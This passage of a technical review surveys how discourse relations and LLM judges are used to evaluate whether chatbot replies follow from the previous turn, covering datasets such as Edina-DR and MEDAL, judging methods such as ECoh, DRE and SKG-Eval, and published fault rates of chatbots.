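Ma and colleagues suggest that comparison is a natural way to structure dialogue, but their filters may explain more of the 74%. In the human chat that Ko and Li used to train GPT-2, "and" accounted for 40.7% of the sentences containing one of eleven common connectives, and "but" for 28.5%. In Edina-DR, "and" belongs to the expansion class, which makes up only 6% of the pairs. The two sets of conversations differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the filters removed most uses of "and".

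Some of the pairs, like the one about the $5 discount, also come from a single utterance, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many. López Cortez and Jacobs found that the relations within one speaker's talk differ from those between speakers. A classifier trained on both kinds of pair learns partly how people explain their own actions, which may not help it label a reply to someone else.

Each writer in the Edina corpus made up both sides of the conversation, so even the pairs that cross turns come from one person. Someone writing both parts always knows what the other speaker meant, so clarifying questions such as "The last bus?" may be rarer than in real conversation.

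The most serious doubt is whether pairs whose connective has been removed resemble pairs that never had one. Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) tested this on newspaper text in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?* They removed the connectives from 100 explicit examples and had two trained students label what remained. The students agreed well with each other (kappa 0.73), but 37 examples received a different label from the original.

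Liu and colleagues call this label shift. The original relation may give way to another, two relations may become equally plausible, or no relation may be left. In an example of the first form, a bank's stock plummeted and "then" its managers recommended suspending the dividend. The original label is temporal, but without "then" the pair tends to suggest a cause. The same can happen in conversation. "I missed the last bus home. Then I rang my sister" is a sequence, but without "then" the phone call looks like a result of missing the bus.

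Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs without connectives and compared its predictions with and without the connectives. Putting the connective back changed the predicted class for about 30% of explicit examples. Adding the connective that annotators had suggested changed it for only about 5% of implicit examples.

They also looked for what makes label shift worse when a connective is removed. The strongest factor was the connective being a conjunction, such as "because", instead of an adverb, such as "then". Short arguments also made it worse, and the connective's ambiguity had the weakest effect. The first two factors are a problem for Edina-DR, because its arguments average about 7 words, compared with 19 in the treebank, and "but", "so" and "because" are all conjunctions. Ma and colleagues' filter for omissible connectives should help, but they chose the connectives using newspaper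 sentences.

Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained this way do well on test pairs made the same way but poorly on naturally implicit pairs, which never had a connective. Ma and colleagues drew their test set from the same automatic extraction, so the 80% does not show how well the network would label a naturally implicit pair such as "I missed the last bus home" and "You'll need a taxi". Ko and Li also tried using the data to train a model to choose connectives in chat, but it gave worse results in preliminary experiments, so they used a million Reddit sentences instead.

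### Asking a language model for the label

A large language model needs no special training set, because a developer can describe the relations in a prompt. Early results were poor. In *Exploring the Potential of ChatGPT on Sentence Level Relations*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave that year's version of ChatGPT pairs from the treebank, with an example of each class.

| Four classes, treebank | Random guessing | ChatGPT (2023) | Best trained model |
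|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit relations, accuracy | 25.7% | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Implicit relations, accuracy | 25.5% | 44.2% | 75.7% |

When no connective joined the two arguments, ChatGPT was probably less accurate than a program that always answers "expansion", the most common implicit relation. It sometimes replied that there was no clear relation between arguments that annotators had linked. If ChatGPT were used to judge a chatbot, this mistake would make good replies look incoherent.

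ChatGPT scored between 94.8% and 97.0% on a separate test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, so its trouble with labelling relations was probably not due to ignorance of cause and effect. Matching a pair of sentences to an abstract category seems to have been a different, harder task.

Relations in conversation were even harder to label. Chan and colleagues tested ChatGPT on STAC, a collection of chat between players of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*. ChatGPT had to find which utterances were connected and name each relation. Its best F1 was 7.4%, compared with 55.7% for a trained discourse parser, a program that finds and labels the links in a text or conversation. *Uncovering the Potential of ChatGPT for Discourse Analysis in Dialogue*, published the same year (2023), reports 25.3% for ChatGPT on STAC. A difference that large suggests that the result depended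 heavily on the prompt or the scoring method, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what ChatGPT could do.

Small models trained for the task still do well on newspaper text. In *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*, Wang and Wu (2026) had a large language model explain why each labelled pair in the treebank has its relation, then trained a much smaller model to predict the relation and generate the explanation. The smaller model reached 73.1% accuracy and an F1 of 68.0% on the four classes, compared with 70.4% and 61.0% for a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. The explanations added little to the accuracy, which was 71.8% without them.

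Newer language models still did poorly with finer labels in 2025. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested models on documents in 12 languages, including transcribed speech. One task was to choose the relation between two stretches of text from 17 labels. In English, GPT-5 was right 45.8% of the time without examples and 40.2% with them.

Some of the errors matter little for judging a chatbot. GPT-5's most common confusion was between a cause and an explanation. "Kim fell because Mary pushed her" gives a cause, while "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before" gives grounds for a belief. The treebank puts both under contingency, so a program that confuses them would still get the class right.

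In another DiscoTrack task, models had to supply the missing connective between two sentences or state that none fits. GPT-5 scored 21.2% in English without examples and 24.4% with them. People did better than every model on the 30 items they tried from each task, but filling in connectives was their worst task too. Bu and colleagues call it partly subjective, which is consistent with the low agreement among López Cortez and Jacobs's students. A text can also be coherent when no connective fits. In the benchmark's example, someone says "Leah" and then "She snoozing on the floor?", which makes sense without one.

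### A recent test on dialogue

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test on conversations. It uses 16 relations from Asher and Lascarides' theory, including question-answer pairs and acknowledgements, which the treebank's four classes leave out.

The dialogues come from *Minecraft*, a game in which players build things out of blocks. One player, the Architect, tells another, the Builder, what to build. Tomisaki and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to translate the English corpus into Japanese. They compared GPT-5.5, given instructions and up to four complete example dialogues, with Llamipa, a parser based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned on 288 dialogues.

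The table gives the weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the separate relations, with common relations counting for more.

| Parser | English | Japanese translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5, one example dialogue | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5, four example dialogues | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Llamipa, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5's improvement with four examples suggests that much of its difficulty was with the corpus's labelling conventions. In English, its F1 on narration, where one event comes after another, rose from 0.00 without examples to 0.68 with four. A model can detect that one block goes down after another and still mispredict when the corpus's annotators would label that "narration".

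High scores on this corpus are weak evidence that a model can label relations in open-domain conversation. Of the 5,824 relations in the test set, 1,765 are "Result", often because the Architect gives an instruction and the Builder carries it out. Only 16 are "Explanation", the relation that best fits "You stayed for one more drink" as a reply to someone who missed a bus. Llamipa got none of those 16 right, and GPT-5.5 with four examples had an F1 of 0.19 on them. On STAC, where players chat and negotiate trades, Llamipa's weighted F1 was only 0.60 in English, with 0.81 for question-answer pairs, 0.65 for results and 0.50 for contrasts.

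Tomisaki and colleagues then tested which parts of its input Llamipa relied on. The input is the new clause, up to 15 earlier clauses, and the labels of the relations among those earlier clauses. They measured Llamipa's F1 with the correct earlier labels, then removed parts of the input.

| Input to Llamipa | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Without the earlier relation labels | 0.38 | 0.47 |
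| Without the words of the earlier clauses | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Hiding every earlier clause lowered the parser's score by only six points. Its input still included the new clause and showed, for example, that the last two steps were an instruction and a result. The game follows such a regular pattern that this is usually enough to predict what comes next. Removing the labels lowered the score more, but some of that loss may have occurred because the parser was not trained on input in that format.

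This finding is a serious problem for using such a parser to evaluate replies. Whether "You can sleep on our sofa" follows depends on the words of the previous turn. If a parser gives nearly the same labels without access to those words, its labels can't show whether the reply fits them. The parser would probably rely on the words more in open-domain conversation, where the next move is harder to guess, but this would need to be tested.

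In the Japanese dialogues, the parser also relied mainly on the connective "demo" ("but") to detect contrasts. Removing the word reduced its F1 on contrasts from 0.73 to 0.11, and the parser then found only 2 of the 46 contrasts it had previously found in clauses with "demo". Removing four other connectives had little effect on the scores. A parser like this would probably recognise "But the trains run until two" as a contrast but miss the contrast in "The trains run until two".

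### Turning a labeller into a measure of a chatbot

Suppose a reliable labeller existed. A developer could use it to evaluate a chatbot as follows:

1. Collect human conversations and take pairs of adjacent turns by different speakers.
2. Give the chatbot the same contexts and collect its replies.
3. Run the same labeller on both sets of pairs.
4. Compare how often each relation occurs, and how often the labeller finds no relation.

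A simple measure of the difference between the two mixes is

D = ½ Σₖ |hₖ − cₖ|

Here hₖ is the share of human pairs with relation k, and cₖ is the share of chatbot pairs. D is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no relation in common. If contingency relations account for 30% of human pairs and 10% of chatbot pairs, and the chatbot makes up the difference with expansions, D is 0.2. This would suggest that the chatbot adds details where people draw conclusions.

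But a low D would not show that the chatbot's replies follow from the previous turn, because errors can cancel out in the totals. This happened in Ko and Li's results, although both sides of each relation were in the same reply. Their GPT-2 used a causal or conditional connective in 65 sentences, and people saw a causal or conditional link in 70, but only 30 sentences had both. Over all the relations, D between GPT-2's connectives and people's judgments works out at about 0.05, although 18.5% of the individual connectives did not match.

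Poor labellers can also make chatbots look good. A program that always outputs "comparison" would label about 74% of Edina-DR correctly and would give D = 0 for every chatbot, including one that replied at random.

A labeller has to separate the kind of relation a reply expresses from whether that relation holds. "So you can get home tonight" is worded as a conclusion, so a program could reasonably label it contingency even if the conclusion doesn't follow. If a chatbot gave a wrong conclusion wherever people gave a right one, its mix of relations could still match theirs.

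A chatbot's mix of relations can also differ from people's even when every reply follows from the previous turn, for example because it offers help or asks questions more often than people do.

The share of replies with no relation is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is sensitive to small error rates. Let t be the true share of replies with no relation, r the rate at which the labeller catches them, and f the rate at which it wrongly flags good replies. The share that it flags is

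flagged = r·t + f·(1 − t)

If 1% of replies have no relation to the previous turn, and the labeller catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 4% of the rest, it flags about 4.8% of all replies. About five in six of those flags are wrong.

Comparing a chatbot with people removes much of this error. If the labeller makes mistakes at the same rates on both, then

chatbot flagged − human flagged = (r − f) · (chatbot t − human t)

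With the same error rates, if the labeller flags 9% of a chatbot's replies and 5% of people's, the true gap is 4 / 0.76, or about 5 percentage points. The calculation fails if the labeller makes more mistakes on one kind of text, for example because it was trained on human writing and a chatbot's wording is different.

Training data for "no relation" is also scarce. Edina-DR has no such class, and NoRel is rare in the treebank. Ko and Li made 300,000 "no relation" examples for their connective model by joining halves of sentences from different Reddit posts. The two halves are usually about different subjects, so these examples have the same weakness as random negative replies.

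Their model labelled 4.4% of the sentences from GPT-2 trained on conversations "no relation". Where at least three of five people agreed on a judgment, they chose that label for about 1% of sentences. The two groups of sentences are not exactly the same, but false alarms probably inflated the model's figure.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to have labelled the relations between adjacent turns in both human and open-domain chatbot conversations and compared the results. The closest work compares relations within a single reply or document.

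Ko and Li come closest because they studied replies in open-domain chat, though they compared connectives, not implicit relations. GPT-2 overused "and" and "but", which accounted for 81.6% of its sentences with a connective, compared with 69.2% of people's. Across all eleven connectives, D is about 0.13.

*A Novel Corpus of Discourse Structure in Humans and Computers* (2021) compares whole documents written by people and by language models. Documents from the model Grover contained an average of 1.71 cause-effect relations, compared with 3.56 in human documents. For some types of relation, such as the cancelled expectations that "although" and "but" signal, annotators rated up to half of the computer-generated instances incoherent. Counting how often each type appears would not reveal this problem. The study used older models, so its results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

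*Under the Surface* (2024) ran a discourse parser on pairs of human and machine-written texts. In Yelp reviews, the human texts contained more temporal and evaluation relations, and the machine texts gave more general background about a place. The relations also varied by type of text, more so in human texts than in machine texts. A developer who compares a chatbot's relations with those in a different kind of human conversation could therefore mistake a difference in setting for a fault in the chatbot.

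### Relations as one input to a coherence score

A labeller can also be useful as one part of a coherence measure. Liu and Strube gave a model each text together with automatic labels for its entities and relations. The table shows how often two versions of their system, built on the language model RoBERTa, assigned the same coherence level (low, medium or high) as human raters.

| Input | Emails, forum posts and reviews | Stories generated by GPT-3 |
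|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Text and entity links | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| Text and relations | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Text, entity links and relations | 63.2% | 66.2% |

Relations helped slightly more than entities, and using both helped most. The gains were small, between three and six points over the text alone. They may understate what relations can contribute, because the labels came from a parser that Liu and Strube describe as far from perfect.

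Adding relations and entity links helped more on unfamiliar kinds of text. A Llama-based version was trained on emails from the company Enron and tested on other emails, forum posts and reviews. Its accuracy was 47.5% with the text alone, 51.0% with relations added, and 53.8% with entity links as well.

One of their examples shows how the labels can change a coherence rating. The writer of an email jokes about a hoax, mentions being busy, asks how the other person is, comments on Enron's share price, and looks forward to hearing about wedding plans. The parser labelled most links between sentences as conjunction or no relation. A Llama model given only the text rated the email's coherence as medium, while the same model with the relation labels rated it low, as the human raters had.

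Friends often talk this way, so a chatbot evaluation that learned from such texts could penalise ordinary changes of subject. Two adjacent turns may also have only one relation between them, so if the labeller gets it wrong, there are no others to outweigh the mistake, as there could be in a whole email. A fair test for dialogue would give a model pairs of turns with and without their relation labels, and measure which version agrees better with people about whether each reply follows.

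## Coherence ratings by people and by language models

Most researchers who evaluate chatbots show a rater a conversation and ask how coherent the reply is, without labeling discourse relations. The rater is now often a language model. Human ratings are also the standard for every other measure. When researchers say that BLEU or a learned metric works badly, they mean that its scores disagree with people's. All of these results therefore depend on the question the human raters answered.

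### What human raters judge

Annotators typically read a context and a reply, then rate the reply from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues collected such ratings for their 1,800 replies. They define coherence as the logical flow and structure of the reply, with a clear narrative or argument. This definition suits an essay better than a six-word remark, and it doesn't mention the previous turn.

A single mark also has to cover several qualities at once. Take four replies to "I missed the last bus home":

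| Reply | On the subject | Consistent with the speaker's earlier turns | Well formed | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can sleep on our sofa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The last bus home is red | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| You can sleep on our sofa (from someone who has said they own no furniture) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sofa you sleeping on can | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A rater who gives the four qualities equal weight would give the last three replies the same score, although only the one about the red bus does not follow from the previous turn. An average of 3 out of 5 is therefore hard to interpret.

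For MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues replaced most of the scale with yes-or-no questions. Annotators read a whole conversation and marked which of eight faults the chatbot had shown. "Incoherent" covers self-contradiction, forgetting or misunderstanding the user, and a lack of logical progression. The guidelines tell annotators not to mark loosely connected ideas as long as they don't contradict anything, so an annotator could leave the red bus reply unmarked. The label "irrelevant" might not apply either, because the reply is about the bus.

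Two people annotated 100 conversations in each of four languages. The table shows how often they gave the same answer, alongside Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Language | "Incoherent": same answer | "Incoherent": alpha | "Irrelevant": alpha | "Non-factual": alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | 74% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| French | 95% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
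| Portuguese | 68% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The French annotators agreed 95% of the time, but they marked so few conversations that chance explains much of that agreement. The differences between languages mean little because each language had only one pair of annotators. But the gap between coherence and factual errors is consistent, and several annotators attributed their disagreements to personal opinion. A fair test of an automatic judge therefore compares its agreement with a person to the agreement between two people, rather than to perfect agreement.

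### How a language model rates a reply

An LLM judge works in these steps:

1. A researcher writes a prompt that defines the quality and sets a scale.
2. A program inserts the context and the reply.
3. The model generates a rating, sometimes after an explanation.
4. The program extracts the number from the model's text and averages it over many replies.
5. The researcher compares the ratings with people's on a sample.

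Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, print a prompt for judging a single reply. In outline, it contains:

- a role: the model is a judge of coherence at the level of one turn
- the question: whether the reply logically follows from the user's last message, addresses what the user asked and reads as a well-formed continuation
- an exclusion: the model should ignore whether the reply is factually correct
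- the message and the reply
- the form of the answer: a single whole number from 1 to 5

The prompt's criterion is close to the definition of a reply that follows from the previous turn, and it sensibly leaves out factual truth. But the prompt combines three questions in one score. "I missed the last bus home" contains no question, so the judge model has to decide what counts as addressing it. The prompt also leaves out everything before the last message, so the judge model can't tell what "it" refers to in "It left early again".

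Another prompt in the same appendix defines coherence as internal consistency and logical structure, and asks for a separate rating of relevance to the user's message. "My last home had a bus in the garden" could score 5 for coherence under that prompt and 1 or 2 under the other, so two studies that report "coherence" from an LLM judge may have measured different things.

The method of judging also affects how closely a model's ratings match human ratings. Zhao and colleagues compared two published methods that both used GPT-3.5 on the same everyday conversations. One had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings and the other 0.63.

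*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, cites studies in which asking the judges for reasoning raised their correlation with human ratings. It also cites evidence that judges weigh criteria inconsistently and that a reply's length can affect their judgments. A preference for length would matter in chat, where a short reply is often best.

A language model's judgments can also change from one run to the next. When Mendonça and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times on the same conversations, its judgments of "incoherent" varied more than its judgments of any other fault, with a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.02 for "unsafe".

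### ECoh: small models trained to judge

Judging coherence with GPT-4 costs money and relies on a model that outsiders can't inspect. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *ECoh*, trained small open models to judge it instead. They treated coherence as yes or no, because annotators have to decide for themselves what counts as a half-coherent reply.

Mendonça and colleagues also wanted harder negative replies than random ones. In one conversation, a customer asks to exchange a dress bought a size too large by mistake. A random negative reply is "I'd like a book about law." Their harder one is "Oh, that's great to hear! I hope it fits perfectly", which is about the dress but ignores the problem.

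To make such replies in bulk, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a conversation and asked for a good reply and a bad one, each with a short explanation. The prompt asked for bad replies with problems such as contradictions or faulty logic. GPT-4 wrote the test replies from the same prompt. The dataset, GenResCoh, has more than 130,000 replies in English, German, Italian, Chinese and French, though French appears only in the test data. One linguist per language checked 100 test examples and found more than 97% appropriate.

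The trained models are versions of Qwen1.5 with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen1.5 is a family of open models. Each trained model reads a context and a reply, writes an explanation and then answers yes or no. The table compares these models with other judges on two tests. F1 in the first test is the average of the F1 scores for coherent and incoherent replies. The second test uses people's relevance ratings of replies by Meena, Mitsuku and humans.

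| Judge | F1 on generated replies | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on random negatives | 0.430 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion), no extra training | 0.890 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.910 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 0.51 |
| ECoh (0.5 billion) | 0.945 | 0.17 |
| ECoh (4 billion) | 0.975 | 0.27 |

ECoh beat its teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on generated replies but did much worse than it on the human ratings. Mendonça and colleagues point out that the older chatbots' mistakes were mostly irrelevant replies, which random negatives imitate well, and that people rated relevance, not coherence. These points explain why RoBERTa did nearly as well as ECoh, but not why GPT-3.5-Turbo did better. ECoh may have partly learned to recognise how a language model writes a deliberately bad reply.

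Some of the labels are also doubtful. In a German test example, a passenger asks a taxi driver the time, and the driver replies that he has no watch and never knows the time. This reply is labeled "bad" with the explanation that a driver ought to know. The reply is odd, but it answers the question. A model trained on pairs like this may reject unhelpful or unlikely replies along with incoherent ones.

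In one chat between two people, one asks what code refactoring is, and the other answers "good question. I don't even know what I am doing". People rated the reply's relevance 1.6 out of 2 on average, but ECoh rejected it as a contradiction. Smaller versions of ECoh also made common-sense errors. When one speaker mentioned heatstroke and the other suggested going indoors, ECoh judged the suggestion incoherent because the first speaker had said they felt relaxed.

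By 2025, much of the research had moved to prompting far larger models. Shil and Samui report correlations with human ratings of 0.51 and 0.43 for ECoh on two collections of conversations, though it is unclear whether they ran the trained model or only a prompt in its style. GPT-4o, prompted with the whole conversation, reached 0.69 and 0.66. MEDAL, a later project from the ECoh team, tests large models as judges.

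### DRE: a small model and a large one together

Zhao and colleagues had found that large models reject nearly all adversarial replies but also many good ones. Their method, DRE, tries to correct this with a model of 66 million parameters trained on valid and adversarial replies. For each new reply, the small model gives a distance from the context, d, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a probability, p, that the reply is valid. These combine as

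s = 1 − d + p

A good reply should have a small d and a large p, so its s should be above 1. DRE then has two stages:

1. The large model reads the reply, the context and the small model's figures. It returns a rating, plus a number for how far those figures influenced it.
2. A program multiplies the rating by s and by the influence number. (The paper's last formula leaves the influence number out, but its text includes it.)

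If the small model strongly predicts that a reply fits, with d = 0.2 and p = 0.9, then s is 1.7, which raises the rating. If d = 0.8 and p = 0.1, then s is 0.3, which lowers it. The table shows correlations with human ratings on DailyDialog++.

| Large model | On its own | With DRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.448 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.615 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3 | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.635 | 0.699 |
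| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.670 | 0.703 |

In this test, the large models contributed little to these gains. The small model reached 0.728 without a large model. Adding GPT-3.5, Gemini or Claude raised that by about 0.02, while adding Llama or DeepSeek lowered it.

The small model had an advantage because it was trained on adversarial replies written to the same instructions as those in the test. For the other two collections, GPT-4 wrote both the valid and the adversarial replies. Zhao and colleagues also trained the small model on DailyDialog++ alone and tested DRE on those two collections, where DRE still helped the large models, though usually by less.

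The main weakness for judging coherence is that the human score averages four qualities, so a metric could match it well by recognising lively, natural replies. Zhao and colleagues also report that agreement between raters ranged from 0.53 to 0.80 and averaged 0.53, which is possible only if nearly every value was about 0.53.

### MEDAL: testing judges on newer chat

Mendonça and colleagues built MEDAL because most benchmarks for dialogue judges use replies from obsolete chatbots. Language models played the users and talked to eight chatbots in six languages, which produced 35,927 usable conversations. GPT-4.1 labelled the faults, and the researchers used its labels to choose 100 conversations per language with a balanced mix of faults. People annotated these 600 conversations, and twelve LLM judges then rated them with the annotators' guidelines as their prompt.

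OpenAI's o3 had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of overall quality, at 0.48. GPT-5 reached 0.46, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correlation, 0.28. The model judges were often more than 85% accurate on individual faults, but most conversations lack any given fault, so F1 on the faults themselves is more informative. Human annotators had higher F1 scores than the best judge on every fault except uninterpretable text, and the differences were statistically significant.

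Judges that reasoned before answering mostly did better because they found more of the faults, although reasoning made little difference to OpenAI's models. Lack of empathy and lack of common sense were the hardest faults to detect, and even the best judges had F1 scores below 0.4 on them. Judges also flagged faults that people did not see. Gemini 2.5 marked more than 150 of the 600 conversations as incoherent.

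MEDAL's main weakness is that GPT-4.1 chose the conversations. Faults that GPT-4.1 tends to miss are probably rare in the test, so the judges may look more sensitive than they are. Each verdict also covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether a judge found the turn that didn't follow from the one before it, or whether the fault was a contradiction between statements ten turns apart.

### SKG-Eval: tracking facts across turns

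Shil and Samui argue that an LLM judge has to keep track of a long conversation internally, with no way for anyone to check that it did. SKG-Eval keeps an explicit record instead. A language model extracts facts from each turn as triples, such as "skipping breakfast", "slows", "metabolism", and a program adds them to a graph. It then scores each reply on three things:

- Relevance is the highest cosine similarity between the user's message and any sentence of the reply, combined with similarity to a reference reply if there is one.
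- Consistency is how well the new people, things and ideas connect to those already in the graph.
- Logic is 1 minus the program's confidence in the clearest contradiction it finds.

In most conversations, relevance, consistency and logic have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. In one example, the chatbot first states that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The later reply scores 0.80 for relevance, 1 for consistency and 0.05 for logic, for a total of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615. A clear contradiction caps the total at 0.40, so the reply fails. The program can also show which two statements conflicted, whereas an LLM judge's explanation may not give the actual basis for its score.

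On two collections of conversations between users and assistants, SKG-Eval's scores for single turns had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings. GPT-4o's correlations were higher when it had the whole conversation (0.69 and 0.66) than when it had only the last message (0.63 and 0.57).

SKG-Eval is much weaker at measuring the link between adjacent turns. Its relevance score is a cosine similarity, so "The last bus home is red" will tend to score higher than "You can sleep on our sofa". For short replies, the program compares the user's message with a text that contains both the message and the reply, so almost any short reply should score as relevant. Shil and Samui concede that the method may miss contradictions that depend on common sense, such as "So you can get home tonight".

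### Whether judges share the chatbots' blind spots

Chatbots and LLM judges are trained on much the same text, and sometimes they are the same model. The objection to LLM judges is that they will give high scores to the replies a chatbot is likely to produce, so fluent, on-topic replies will score well whether or not they follow from the previous turn.

Most of the evidence is against the simplest form of this objection, that shared words mislead the judge. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the adversarial replies in DailyDialog++. In *Emphasising Structured Information*, GPT-4's correlations with human ratings on ordinary and adversarial replies were 0.43 and 0.43 with one judging method, and 0.43 and 0.47 with another. The paper nevertheless describes language models as poor at handling adversarial replies. Its figures need some caution because it reports very different significance values for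 nearly identical correlations.

Chatbots' own mistakes look different from adversarial replies, though. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, someone asks how a weekend in Paris was, and the reply praises the Great Wall and the Chinese food. The reply is fluent, enthusiastic and about travel, but it describes the wrong country. A large model judging alone gave it 4.3 out of 5, against 4.5 for a sensible reply about the Eiffel Tower. DRE gave the Great Wall reply 1.2. This is a single example chosen to make DRE look good, but it is the kind of failure we would expect if the objection is right.

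In a similar Chinese conversation from MEDAL, a user who has just passed their driving test wants to celebrate, and the chatbot recommends a bar and then a cocktail. Each turn follows from the one before. GPT-4.1 gave the conversation 5 out of 5, while a person gave it 2 because the chatbot never mentioned drink-driving.

LLM judges can also give nearly everything a high score. Shil and Samui used an LLM judge to score conversations by six models, and every model's average was between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. They report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.73 between the judge's and people's rankings of the models, but their published scores give 0.33. Both figures are weak evidence because they come from only six models and the conversations were designed to contain the contradictions that SKG-Eval checks for.

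*Dialogue SWE-Bench* compared a language model's ratings with people's on 360 conversations between coding agents and users. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The model may have been rating mainly fluency, or coherence may be harder for it to rate, as it is for people. In a test by Gandhi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5 for similarity of meaning and 0.34 for "intentionality". That gap may be due to chance, because with only 50 replies the true correlation for intentionality could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57.

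The clearest sign that these models share a bias is that ECoh, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen all mistakenly marked human replies as incoherent when they were only unhelpful. All three were trained as assistants, and they seem to rate other speakers by the standards of an assistant. If so, they will underrate people, who often reply with a joke or a noncommittal answer, and any comparison that relies on their ratings will favour chatbots over humans.

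None of these studies directly tested whether a judge overlooks the mistakes of its own model family. Zhao and colleagues did not have GPT-4 rate its own replies, and Mendonça and colleagues left out GPT-4's rating of its own explanations. These were sensible precautions against favouritism, but the size of any favouritism remains unknown. A direct test would have several models each judge replies from all of them, then use human ratings to check whether each judge misses more faults in its own family's replies. The judges above are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

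### Asking which relation holds

None of these prompts has the judge identify the relation between the reply and the previous turn. *RankJudge* (2026) comes closest. It gives a judge two conversations, one with a single flawed reply. The judge has to choose the better conversation and classify the flaw as one of seven types, including evasion, disorganisation and a missed need for clarification. Requiring the classification makes it harder for a judge to be right by luck.

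A prompt about relations could work in a similar way:

1. Name the relation that the reply's wording suggests, from a list that includes cause, contrast, detail, time order, answer, acknowledgement, clarification question, comment and "none".
2. Write the link out in full, with whatever the speakers left unsaid.
3. Decide whether that link makes sense.

| Reply to "I missed the last bus home" | Relation suggested | Link written out | Makes sense? |
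|---|---|---|---|
| You can sleep on our sofa | Cause | You can't get home, so you need somewhere to sleep, and we have a sofa | Yes |
| So you can get home tonight | Cause | The last bus has gone, so you can get home | No |
| The last bus home is red | Detail | You missed the bus, and it is red | No |

Writing out the link between a reply and the previous turn would separate the relation that the reply claims from whether that relation holds, which labelling alone does not do. It would also show developers whether a low average score comes from, say, bad conclusions or irrelevant detail, which probably need different remedies. People could check the written link, which is easier than arguing over whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4.

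The judge might name the wrong relation. In the test by Bu and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the right label out of 17 less than half the time. A wrong label would do little harm if the written link were sound. A more serious risk is that a model asked to find a link will invent one, as an imaginative reader can for the bus in the garden. A model can also write a neat explanation for a wrong verdict, as ECoh did in its remark about heatstroke.

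A simple control would be to give the judge replies from unrelated conversations and count how often it still finds a link to the previous turn. Researchers could then test the judge with and without the question about relations, using pairs of replies on the same subject that differ only in whether they follow from the previous turn.

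## How often recent chatbots fail to follow the last turn

Average coherence scores combine several kinds of error, so the best evidence on how often replies fail to follow the last turn comes from studies that label each kind separately. These studies suggest that replies that ignore the user or wander off the subject were common in 2021 and rare by 2026. Newer models still make mistakes about meaning, such as contradictions and impossible suggestions, and lose information that a user gives over several turns.

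### Four chatbots from 2021

ABC-Eval, the turn-by-turn labelling method from Finch and colleagues, has 16 yes-or-no labels. Besides the ones for ignoring the user and bringing in unrelated information, they include one for starting a new topic and one for developing or asking about an idea from the previous turn.

Finch and colleagues picked their chatbots in October 2021. In a pilot, they dropped two of six candidates, which could write reasonable single replies but could not hold a long conversation. Students then held 100 conversations with each of the other four, with about 15 chatbot replies per conversation.

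| Fault | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Ignores the user | about 10% |
| Contains something irrelevant | 10–20%, depending on the chatbot |
| Breaks common sense | 15–20% |
| Shows a lack of empathy or misreads an emotion | 5–15% |
| Is hard to understand | under 1% |

Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetition appeared in about 5% of replies. If 10% of replies ignore the user, independently of one another, a conversation with 15 replies has a 79% chance of containing at least one such reply (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because these failures tend to cluster in conversations that are going badly.

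The labels for ignoring the user and for irrelevance also helped predict how highly the students rated a conversation. The chatbots' ability to express knowledge predicted these ratings poorly.

### Dialogues written by GPT-3.5

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) looked for faults in the writing of a newer model, GPT-3.5. They read 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of 1.5 million that the model wrote by expanding simple commonsense facts into short stories and then into conversations. They compared the faults with those in Finch and colleagues' data.

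| Fault | GPT-3.5 dialogues | Chatbots from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other, such as empathy | 6% | 13% |

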